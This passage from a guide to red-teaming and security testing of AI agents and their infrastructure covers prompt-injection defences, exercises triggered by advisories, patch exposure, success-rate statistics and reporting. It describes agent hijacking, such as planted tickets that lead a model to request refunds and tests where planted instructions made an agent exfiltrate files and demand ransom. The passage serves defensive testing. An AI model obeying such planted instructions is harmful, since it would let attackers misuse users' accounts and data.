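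That is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers, whose company makes agent security tools, used one small model and one type of adaptive attack. They acknowledge that the disguise may also have made the instructions less persuasive to the agent. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed while under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

Other systems have blocked every attack in a test, but they reduced success on ordinary tasks by very different amounts. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns a company's written policy into checks on tool calls, lowered task success by 8.3 percentage points. *SPA* (2026) stopped all 949 attacks with strict rules on where untrusted text may go, but task success fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many legitimate tasks failed because they required passing text from one tool to another.

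Stricter rules don't always make an agent less useful. In *Environment Steering* (2026), rules on the flow of data lowered attack success and raised average task success, although they blocked some safe actions by one model. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) partly explains such differences by pointing out that a check can enforce a rule only if it has the information the rule depends on. The shop's refund service can apply a narrow rule because it has a record of who owns each order. A check with access only to the amount would have to block many good refunds to stop the bad ones.

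Most of these systems have been tested mainly against fixed lists of attacks, so their low attack success rates deserve some of the same suspicion as those of the broken defences. Unlike those defences, a check with fixed rules gives the same answer however persuasive the prompt was. Testers can try the forbidden requests directly, then use the attack model to look for harmful combinations of permitted ones, such as looking up an order and emailing its details to somebody else.

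They also need to test ordinary requests. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a standard attack on two current models never succeeded, even without a defence. A strict list of approved payees still blocked seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. After each permission change, the shop should therefore rerun a set of normal requests, including a customer's first refund, and count how many the new rules refuse.

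## Rehearsing an attack in the hours after a flaw is disclosed

The shop's exercise tests the stack only as it is that week. If the gateway's maintainers disclose a critical flaw a month later, an attacker may have a working exploit before anybody at the shop has read the advisory, and the test report won't help the shop find the flaw.

New flaws now appear too quickly for yearly tests to keep up. Microsoft fixed a record 600-plus in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Martin reports that the Linux kernel project fixed over a thousand in October. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months (iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*).

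Some findings of an annual test stay relevant for longer, such as shared passwords and overly broad permissions. These tend to remain until somebody fixes them, and they help an intruder who gets in through any flaw. But an annual test doesn't show how the shop's staff would cope with a new flaw on a Friday evening. A shorter exercise that starts when a real advisory appears can test this several times a year.

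### An exercise that starts with an advisory

The control group chooses a trigger for the exercise, such as the next critical flaw in the gateway, inference server or retrieval software that an attacker can exploit without a login. The date depends on when such a flaw is disclosed. Staff respond to the advisory as they normally would, and only the control group knows that testers will also imitate an attack. Some hosting providers need two weeks to approve a test, so the organization has to arrange permission in advance. The exercise must never delay the real fix.

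Suppose an advisory and a patch appear at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The gateway mishandles an optional field in incoming requests, which lets the sender run code on the server. The table gives invented results in hours and minutes since the advisory appeared.

| Step | What happens | Clock reading to record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find affected systems | Staff look for every copy of the gateway, including test installations | When somebody reads the advisory; when the list is complete | 2:10; 3:30 |
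| Decide exposure | Staff work out whether an outsider's request can reach the flaw | When they decide | 4:15 |
| Apply a temporary control | The front end removes the optional field, and network rules block other routes to the gateway | When the control protects the last copy | 5:30 |
| Simulate exploitation | Testers imitate an intruder on the gateway | The testers' first action | 8:00 |
| Detect | Staff notice the activity | First alert; when a person recognises an intrusion | 8:05; 8:50 |
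| Contain | Staff cut the gateway off from other systems | When the testers' last connection fails | 9:40 |
| Patch | Staff install the fixed version | When the patch is available; when the last copy has it | 0:00; 26:00 |
| Retest | Testers repeat the attack on a patched replica, and staff try ordinary requests | When the attack fails and the requests work | 27:30 |

The clock starts when the advisory is published because attackers can read it from that moment. Starting it when someone at the shop opened the advisory would leave out a delay of more than two hours. The temporary control was in place well before hour 20, when the first attack on Langflow came, but the patch wasn't. Neither would have been in place in time to stop an attacker as fast as Anthropic's best model, which wrote one exploit in just under an hour.

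The front end passes customers' requests to the gateway, so an attacker might be able to reach the flaw from the internet even though the gateway has no public address. Staff could easily miss this and decide that the patch can wait. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, requires cloud companies to judge whether somebody could reach a flaw over the internet, which it considers a stricter test than whether the system is publicly exposed.

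FedRAMP also tells companies to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. This is a sensible default for the shop because official ratings are often missing. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity reports that the US agency CISA has rated only 45.8% of publicly listed flaws for automation and impact, though Garrity's company sells its own ratings.

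The testers also do their own search for copies of the gateway. If they find a test installation that the staff missed, the temporary control isn't complete, and its timer keeps running.

### Three ways to simulate the exploit

| Method | Safety | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless stand-in: a script on the live gateway imitates what an intruder would do after breaking in | High, because testers don't use the flaw and can remove the script | Good for detection and containment; doesn't test the flaw, the temporary control or the patch |
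| Vulnerable replica: testers run a real exploit against an isolated copy | High, if the copy holds no real keys or data and can't connect to production | Good for the flaw, the control and the patch; poor for detection unless its alerts go to the usual staff |
| Real exploit under control: testers use it on one live server | Lowest, because it could crash the server, damage data or leave a way in for others | Highest, because it tests the whole path |

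The shop can combine the first two methods. On the live gateway, the testers run a stand-in that starts an unusual program and contacts an address they own, and they see whether anybody reacts. On the replica, they run the exploit once without protection, once with the temporary control and once with the patch. The unprotected run has to succeed, because otherwise the later failures could just mean that the exploit doesn't work.

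A replica never matches the live system completely. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), even AISI's Zero Energy range had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most company networks. The shop's replica could lack an old firewall exception that somebody added to the live cluster and forgot.

Running a real exploit on a live server is worth the risk only if the testers can't answer an important question using the replica, such as whether the cloud host's filter blocks the attack. The testers should first stop customers' requests from reaching that server and remove its real keys. Somebody must read all the exploit code, because code from a stranger may contain malware and code from an AI model may do more than the testers asked for. The exploit should only create an empty file. Afterwards, the shop should rebuild the server from a clean copy.

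### Calculating exposure

A company can estimate the effect of faster patching by counting server-hours, where one server-hour is one server left unpatched for one hour after an exploit exists. For example, a retailer might patch 40 servers with the same flaw at a steady pace over one week (168 hours), with an exploit appearing at hour 20.

At hour 20, 40 × (168 − 20) / 168, or about 35, of the servers are still unpatched. That number falls steadily to zero over the next 148 hours, so on average half of the 35 are unpatched during that time. The total exposure is therefore:

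40 × (168 − 20)² / (2 × 168) ≈ 2,608 server-hours

If the retailer finishes in 24 hours, the same calculation gives 40 × (24 − 20)² / (2 × 24), or about 13. The next table adds two other schedules and an exploit that appears at hour 1.

| Time to patch all 40 servers | Exposure if the exploit appears at hour 20 | Exposure if it appears at hour 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 168 hours | 2,608 server-hours | 3,320 server-hours |
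| 72 hours | 751 server-hours | 1,400 server-hours |
| 48 hours | 327 server-hours | 920 server-hours |
| 24 hours | 13 server-hours | 441 server-hours |

The figure of 13 depends heavily on when the exploit appears. If it appears at hour 1, a company that patches within a day still has 441 server-hours of exposure.

The calculation assumes that a working patch is available at hour 0, that staff install it at a constant pace day and night, and that they use no temporary controls. It also assumes that all 40 servers are equally easy to reach.

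The calculation leaves out how many attackers there are, how quickly they work and what each server holds. If an attacker scans the whole internet within minutes of hour 20 and breaks into every vulnerable server, they get about 35 servers under the one-week schedule and about seven under the 24-hour schedule. Faster patching then reduces break-ins only fivefold, although it reduces server-hours almost 200-fold. The calculation also stops counting a server once it's patched, even if an intruder got in earlier and is still there.

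Server-hours are more useful for comparing plans. Suppose ten of the 40 servers accept requests from the internet. If staff patch those ten first, at the one-week schedule's pace, they finish them in 42 hours, and the ten have about 58 server-hours of exposure. The ten would have about 652 if staff patched all 40 in random order. A temporary control can reduce exposure more than changing the patching order. If it blocks the attack on every server from hour 22, total exposure under the one-week schedule falls from 2,608 server-hours to 70.

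### When exploitation comes before the patch

Suppose attackers start exploiting a zero-day 50 hours before its patch comes out. All 40 servers are vulnerable for those 50 hours, a total of 2,000 server-hours. Patching in a day instead of a week would reduce the total exposure from 5,360 server-hours to 2,480, but even instant patching couldn't bring it below 2,000. The patch also wouldn't remove an intruder who was already inside.

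NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) therefore advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in. Some of the shop's exercises should start from that assumption, with testers already running code on one component and no advisory to warn the staff. The first exercise started this way on the gateway. Since nobody knows where the next zero-day will be, the shop should choose another component each time, such as the intake software that opens customers' attachments.

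**Segmentation** divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. To test it, the testers try to connect from the intake software to every other system in the inventory. The software needs to reach the document store but not the refund tool or the website. The testers should also try to combine minor weaknesses, because the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, warns that a chain of lower-severity flaws can cause serious harm.

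The shop times how long it takes to revoke credentials, as it did with the gateway's keys. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* recommends automating password resets and account lockouts, and detecting stolen credentials within minutes. Automation would have helped when the only employee who could revoke the provider key was asleep. But a false alarm could then disable a working service, so the shop should also time how long it takes to restore access.

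After an advisory, staff can write an alarm for the request that triggers the flaw. They can't do this for a zero-day, so they have to detect what the intruder does after getting in. An alarm should go off whenever the intake software starts a command line or contacts an unfamiliar address, however the attacker got in. The testers record when the first alarm goes off and how far they have got by then.

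Staff may hesitate to isolate a component if they think customers will lose service. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests that company boards ask whether their most important services could continue if a critical system were compromised. The shop can test this for its assistant by disconnecting the intake software for an hour and having support workers read new attachments on a separate computer.

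### Official advice on patch speed

In 2026, British, Australian, New Zealand and American agencies all called for faster patching, with internet-facing systems first, but they differ on how fast.

In May, Britain's NCSC warned of a "patch wave" as AI exposes old weaknesses in software. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the agency told organisations to start with the systems on their perimeter and work inwards, and to turn on automatic updates. SQ Magazine (2026) reports that the NCSC's vulnerability management guidance, republished the same day, lists "update by default" among its principles.

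On 1 December, after two models solved Zero Energy, the NCSC asked for patches on internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". It now considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach similar capability during 2027, which leaves companies limited time to prepare.

Australia has had a 48-hour patching rule for some time. ZDNET's *Australia directs businesses to apply critical security patches faster* describes advice to patch or mitigate critical flaws within 48 hours, even at small businesses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Patching applications and operating systems* (2025) gave organisations a month to patch servers that don't face the internet, or 48 hours in high-threat environments if the vendor rated the flaw critical or a working exploit existed.

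In April 2026, the Australian agency recommended a "daily patching mentality", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre adopted report on frontier models' impact on cyber security* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's critical alert of 17 November, *Vulnerabilities are moving quickly, so patch, protect, prevent*, calls for faster patching but sets no new deadline in hours. It reports that attackers exploited some flaws within 48 hours of a patch or advice becoming available, so an organisation that takes the full 48 hours to patch may be too late. If an organisation can't patch at once, the alert recommends restricting exposure and adding temporary controls.

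NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) doesn't set a number of hours either, but it advises organisations to patch frequently. It suggests that senior leaders ask how their staff would manage if they had to patch more often. An exercise triggered by an advisory would help to answer that question.

The most detailed deadlines come from CISA, whose new directive for US federal civilian agencies takes effect on 7 December. CISA (2026) explains that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting on internet-facing systems, Cybersecurity Dive gives these deadlines:

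| Can attackers automate the exploit? | Control they would gain | Deadline | Check for an earlier break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Total | Three days | Required |
| Yes | Partial | Three days | Not required |
| No | Total | Three days | Required |
| No | Partial | Two weeks | Not required |

Other flaws have longer deadlines, so agencies can concentrate on the most dangerous ones. The required check for an earlier break-in is valuable because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Private companies don't have to follow the directive, though CISA recommends that they take the same approach.

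Three days is still a long time when attackers have an exploit. If the exploit appeared at hour 20, the 40-server retailer would have 751 server-hours of exposure. The directive also relies on CISA's list of exploited flaws, which can lag behind the attacks, as it did with Langflow. FedRAMP, which adopted CISA's deadlines for cloud companies, describes them as maximum times and tells companies to act much faster. It also accepts a temporary fix that makes the flaw unreachable from the internet or stops attackers from automating the exploit.

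The shop should follow the NCSC's advice for flaws that strangers can reach, including those in the gateway. CISA's factors are more useful for deciding which of the remaining patches can wait.

### The risk of a rushed update

A patch can break the service it protects. If a new gateway version changes how the gateway passes on customers' identities, the refund tool might reject every request. Patching deadlines can also interrupt a service when no patch exists. According to Cybersecurity Dive, vendors sometimes need more than three days to write a patch, so federal agencies may have to disconnect important systems while they wait.

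Companies that install every release immediately also risk installing tampered packages, such as the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026. NCSC New Zealand warns about Shai-Hulud, malware that attackers used to compromise major open-source packages.

Delaying ordinary updates by a week reduces this risk, but the same delay greatly increases exposure when a release fixes a serious flaw. If an exploit were available at hour 20, the 40-server retailer would have 6,400 server-hours of exposure if it waited a week and then patched over 24 hours. Running a two-hour trial before the same 24-hour rollout would result in only 30 server-hours, compared with 13 if the rollout started immediately.

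The shop should therefore use those two hours to install the patch on the replica, run a set of ordinary requests and watch for connections to unfamiliar addresses. Malware that stays inactive at first would pass this trial, so the shop should also keep the gateway's permissions narrow. If the trial goes well, staff patch one live copy, check that customers can still get answers and refunds, and then patch the rest. They keep a way to return to the old version, with the temporary control still in place.

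Some updates need less attention. Australian guidance for company boards, summarised by the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), recommends automatic patching where the operational impact is low. The shop could let staff web browsers update automatically but require the trial for updates to the gateway, because every conversation passes through it.

The exercise can test whether staff skip these checks under pressure. While staff are dealing with the advisory, the testers offer them a harmless package on the replica, labeled as an urgent fix but missing from the maintainers' official release page. Staff should refuse to install it. If they install it, the shop should set up its update system to accept packages only from approved sources.

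## Measuring, reporting and retesting

A single forged request can show that the shop's refund service doesn't check who owns an order. If the refund goes through, the service has failed, however many other requests it rejected. A planted ticket that gets the model to request the same refund may work once and then fail five times in a row, so the testers have to repeat the attack and report its success rate.

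| Pass or fail | Rate |
|---|---|
| The refund service accepts a request for another customer's order | A planted ticket leads the model to request that refund |
| The gateway accepts a default key | A testing agent finds a planted flaw |
| A revoked key still works | Support workers approve an improper refund |
| The replica installs an altered package | Staff notice an intruder within an hour |

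Sending the same request 100 times adds little to a test of a pass-or-fail check. Testers learn more by varying the customer, the amount and the route, because the web page may have a check that the API behind it lacks. A few software flaws, such as race conditions, are intermittent, so testers have to repeat those tests, as they do with prompts.

One attack can produce both types of result. With the planted ticket, the model requested the refund in four of 16 attempts, and the refund service rejected all four requests.

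### How many trials a rate needs

Four successes in 16 attempts is a rate of 25%, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 52%. With 40 successes in 160 attempts, the interval would narrow to roughly 19% to 32%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many attempts.

A result of zero also leaves a range. Suppose an attack fails in all 60 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is:

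p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The testers can't rule out a rate of nearly one in 20. Dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer without a calculator.

Low success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of succeeding at least once in 200 independent tries. The next table combines the two calculations.

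| Trials without a success | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that an attack with that rate works within 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

The shop should therefore choose the number of trials by estimating how many tries an attacker would get. If a stranger could send 200 hostile messages before anybody noticed, 60 clean trials give little assurance that all 200 would fail. The shop could run 3,000 trials on the replica, but it may be cheaper to suspend accounts after a few suspicious messages, or to rely on a check in the refund service that doesn't depend on chance.

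### When trials aren't independent

These formulas assume that every trial has the same chance of success and that no trial affects another. Testers can accidentally break the second assumption by setting the model to give the same answer every time, in which case 60 repeats of one prompt amount to a single trial. Trials that share a chat or memory can also influence each other, so each trial should start from a clean state.

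The first assumption rarely holds, because some attacks are much harder than others. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in which planted instructions were meant to make it carry out five harmful tasks. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% when each attack was tried 25 times. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always have included a success, so some attacks must have kept failing while others worked easily.

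The average also combined tasks of very different severity. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. A company needs the rate for each task, because agents with the same average can differ in how often they carry out the ransom attack.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this variation by estimating how success rates are spread across requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the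 fifteenth, so a test with one try per request would have ranked the two incorrectly for an attacker willing to try many times.

Their method still treats the attempts on each request as independent, which isn't true of an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. CAISI's staff and the UK's AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for the 2024 model and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. A confidence interval for the old attack would not have predicted this rise, because it accounts only for sampling error. The shop should report "no successes in 60 trials of these prompts", never "a risk below 4.9%", and should treat any measured rate as closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

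### Deciding what counts as a success

A success rate also depends on who or what judges each attempt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave a rate of 96.0%, while an AI judge that looked for a specific and convincing answer gave 2.7%. In 31 of 50 selected answers from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

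Using the same judge throughout doesn't fully solve this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that attackers can each fool half the time. A judge that is right about 80% of answers from each system could still report attack success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different mistakes on each. The same could happen when the shop compares its assistant before and after a model change.

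The testers don't need an AI judge for the shop's two goals, because the payment records and the planted code show whether an attack worked. When the result is a matter of judgement, such as whether an answer reveals a private complaint in different words, a person should check a sample from each version of the system.

### Measures for the report

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
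|---|---|---|
| Coverage by layer | Agreed tests completed in each layer, with a list of those left out | One shallow test can make a layer look covered |
| Reproduction rate | Successes divided by attempts that reached the target | The best of many tries can look like a single try |
| Cost and time to success | Spending on all runs divided by successes; time for each run, including failures | The fastest run can look typical |
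| Time to detection | From the first hostile action until a person recognises an attack | Attacks that nobody noticed disappear from the average |
| Time to containment | From the first hostile action until the testers' last access fails | Staff may close one route while a stolen key still works |
| Furthest asset reached | The most valuable data or system that testers proved they could reach | Testers may have stopped because of the rules or the clock |

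One attack can appear far more successful than another because the study allowed it more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack counted as a success if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the second had only one response per request. With 392 tries, even an attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. A report should therefore give the number of tries allowed per goal alongside any reproduction rate.

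*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes a related weakness in the ordinary success rate, which counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses its whole budget. The paper proposes a single score that gives less credit to slower attacks, which could help researchers rank them. The shop should still keep success and cost separate, since a $300 attack is worthwhile to an attacker if it exposes every customer's record.

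Cost figures need to include failed runs. Suppose a testing agent gets five runs. One finds the provider key for $10, and the other four cost $50 each and find nothing. The expected cost of a success is then closer to $210 than $10, though one success is too few to be very confident in that estimate. The report should give both figures, because an attacker might still succeed on the first run.

Average detection times leave out the worst cases, the attacks that nobody detected. If staff noticed three attacks after 10, 20 and 30 minutes but never noticed a fourth that ran for 72 hours, the average is only 20 minutes. Reporting "three of four detected, the other missed for 72 hours" is much more useful.

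Knowing the furthest asset testers reached is of little use without knowing where they started. Testers who started with code running on the gateway and reached the sales data have shown a serious weakness inside the cluster, but they haven't shown that an outsider could reach that data.

### Severity when expertise is cheap

Severity ratings usually combine how much damage a flaw could do with how easy or likely exploitation is. Estimates of ease or likelihood often assume that few people have the skill or patience to write the exploit. That assumption is now less reliable. In one case, an AI model took full control of Windows through a flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited.

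In its severity ratings, the shop can replace "requires an expert" with evidence from its own test, such as "an agent did this in three of five runs, at $40 a run". It should lower a rating only for obstacles that a better model wouldn't remove, such as needing a password for the cloud account, provided no other finding exposes that password. Complicated code doesn't justify a lower rating, because a better model could work through it. Even if the testers' agent failed, the rating should allow for a stronger model succeeding next year.

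For AI agents, the OWASP AI Exchange adds four considerations: how much the agent can do without a person, whether the compromise persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anybody can undo the harm. By these criteria, a false note in an assistant's memory would rate higher than a rude reply, though both may start with the same prompt. The Exchange also warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it was rare in testing.

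The Exchange also lets testers take detection into account. If an attack works but sets off an alert, a fast enough response may make the remaining risk acceptable. How fast is enough depends on how long the attacker needs. Containing an intruder in 100 minutes could stop somebody who copies a few records an hour, but not an attacker who downloads the whole document store in five minutes, so a finding that allows the fast download should keep its full rating.

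Rating flaws one at a time also misses the risk of combining them. Suppose the testers find a wiki page that reveals an internal address, a service at that address with no login, and a database password in the service's settings. A scanner might rate the first two as low severity. Together, the three flaws lead to customer records, so the report should rate the whole route and identify the step that is easiest to block.

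### More findings than staff can fix

In a September 2026 review, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described how financial firms were using AI models to look for flaws in their systems. Firms told the FCA that their ability to find flaws was growing faster than their ability to respond to them. Experts often discarded a substantial share of the models' findings, but the genuine flaws that remained could still put considerable pressure on engineers.

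The FCA says work may pile up at several stages, including checking findings, testing patches, approving emergency changes and proving that a fix worked. Its review, which introduces no new rules, summarises what firms reported about themselves and contains no figures on backlogs, so it can't show how common or serious the problem is. But its account fits the UK government's hackathons, where the Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that repairs still had to go through the ordinary patching process, however quickly a model had found the flaw.

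More testing can make things worse if engineers can't keep up with the flaws it finds. Suppose agents report 60 flaws a month at the shop, reviewers reject a quarter, and engineers can fix six a week. The shop then has 45 genuine flaws to fix each month but fixes only about 26, so the backlog grows by about 19 a month. Adding another agent would make it grow faster. The shop should scan less often, or move money from finding flaws to fixing them, until the two rates are closer.

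The shop also needs a better way to rank flaws than by score alone. Firms told the FCA that they increasingly consider the disruption a complete attack path could cause. The FCA suggests weighing how exploitable and exposed a flaw is, whether it can form part of a chain, which controls already limit it, and which business services depend on the affected system. The shop would therefore start with flaws that a stranger could chain together to reach customer records or refunds, even if each has a modest score.

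Existing controls can justify giving a finding lower priority. In one of the government hackathons, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. The team should confirm that such a mechanism works before relying on it.

Many findings may share a cause. Guidance summarised in Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* recommends addressing root causes as well as individual flaws. If 12 of the shop's 45 findings are API endpoints that lack ownership checks, engineers could fix all 12 by adding one check to the code those endpoints share. Testers would still need to try each endpoint.

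If a finding can't be fixed right away, the organization should name an owner, apply a temporary control if it can, and set a date to reconsider the delay. Without a date, an accepted risk tends to become permanent, even if the obstacle that justified the delay is gone a few months later.

### Regression tests and retests

A regression test repeats an old attack to check that a weakness hasn't returned. The forged refund request is easy to automate because the service must reject it every time, and a single accepted request should block the release.

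A retest for prompt injection needs a threshold for how many attempts can succeed before it blocks a release. If an attack has always worked 1% of the time, 60 trials will produce at least one success about 45% of the time. A rule that blocked the release after any success would stop nearly half of all releases when nothing had changed, and engineers would soon learn to ignore it. Running 300 independent trials and blocking the release only if more than eight succeed would stop fewer than 1% of unchanged releases. If the attack's success rate rose to 5%, the same rule would block the release more than 95% of the time. The team would still have to decide whether a 1% success rate is tolerable.

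Retesting a repair has similar limits. If the planted ticket succeeded in four of 16 attempts before a change and in none of 16 afterwards, the change probably helped, but the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 17%. The repair may also have blocked only the old wording. Testers should therefore repeat the original ticket and also rerun the adaptive attack with the same budget.

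| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, including an update by an outside provider | Prompt injection trials, the adaptive attack and ordinary requests |
| The system prompt or retrieval settings | Planted documents, and searches as two customers |
| A tool or its permissions | Forged calls, and an inventory of what the tool's credential can do |
| The gateway or inference server | Logins, default keys, administrative functions and internal connections |
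| Only the models available to attackers | The code search, and attacks that failed or cost too much last time |

The last row is easy to forget because nothing in the shop has changed. AISI used frontier models to look for mistakes in its own cloud settings and plans to repeat this as models improve. Methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results, so the shop shouldn't expect an automatic rerun to replace a tester.

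To compare a retest fairly with the first test, testers need the model version, settings, prompts, permissions and full sequence of actions from the first test. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers often can't correct a faulty comparison afterwards unless they kept very detailed logs. The contract should require these logs, since the shop may hire a different firm next time.

### Keeping the report safe

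An attacker could use a good red team report to break in, so the organization should encrypt it and limit access to people who need it. Exploit code and detailed logs should go in a separate file that even fewer people can open. Managers can work from a summary of harms, costs and deadlines. Engineers need the steps to reproduce each finding, but only for the systems they maintain.

The shop should keep the report off the staff wiki and out of the ticket system, because the assistant that the report describes could search for it there.

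According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, buyers should expect a testing firm to give specific answers about how long it keeps data, who can see it, and whether an outside model provider receives it. The contract should set a date after the retest for the firm to delete its copies. If the testers found a new flaw in the open-source gateway, the shop should also report it privately to the maintainers, because other companies run the same code.

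### Judging a report from outside

Customers, insurers and auditors may have to judge a test they did not watch. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* is meant to help buyers tell meaningful tests from superficial "jailbreak-only" ones. Its warning signs, according to Help Net Security, include stock prompts presented as original work, claims of complete coverage, and scores that nobody outside the firm can reproduce.

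The tools should also suit the attacker the test is meant to imitate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to testing a bank, where lockpicks are useful against the doors but may arouse suspicion when the aim is to fool the staff. Similarly, bringing only a library of prompts limits in advance which weaknesses a tester can find.

An outsider who can't see the whole report can still ask for the log entries behind one severe finding and the name of the person who accepted the risk of leaving one component untested. The checklist below covers the rest.

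| Question | A sound report | Signs of a shallow one |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers attack? | Results for every component in the inventory | Only prompts and answers |
| What did they leave out? | Untested parts, with reasons and owners | "Full coverage", or no list |
| Who was the attacker? | Stated access, budget, time and model | "A hacker", or a standard tool with default settings |
| Where did the test run? | Production or replica for each finding, with differences in permissions | An unnamed "test environment" |
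| How often did each attack work? | Successes, attempts, tries allowed and method of judging | One screenshot, or a percentage without a total |
| Did the attacks adapt? | Number of rounds, and what the attacker could learn from each | A fixed list of published prompts |
| What harm did the testers prove? | A planted record read or a test refund issued | A list of version numbers or forbidden words |
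| Did defenders notice? | Times for every attack, including missed ones | No mention, or an average of the successes |
| How did the testers rate severity? | Reasons that another tester could check, including combined flaws | A single score with no explanation |
| Who checked the findings? | A named person, with evidence for each | Unreviewed output from an AI agent |
| What happened next? | An owner and date for each repair, and a retest | "Fixed" with no evidence |
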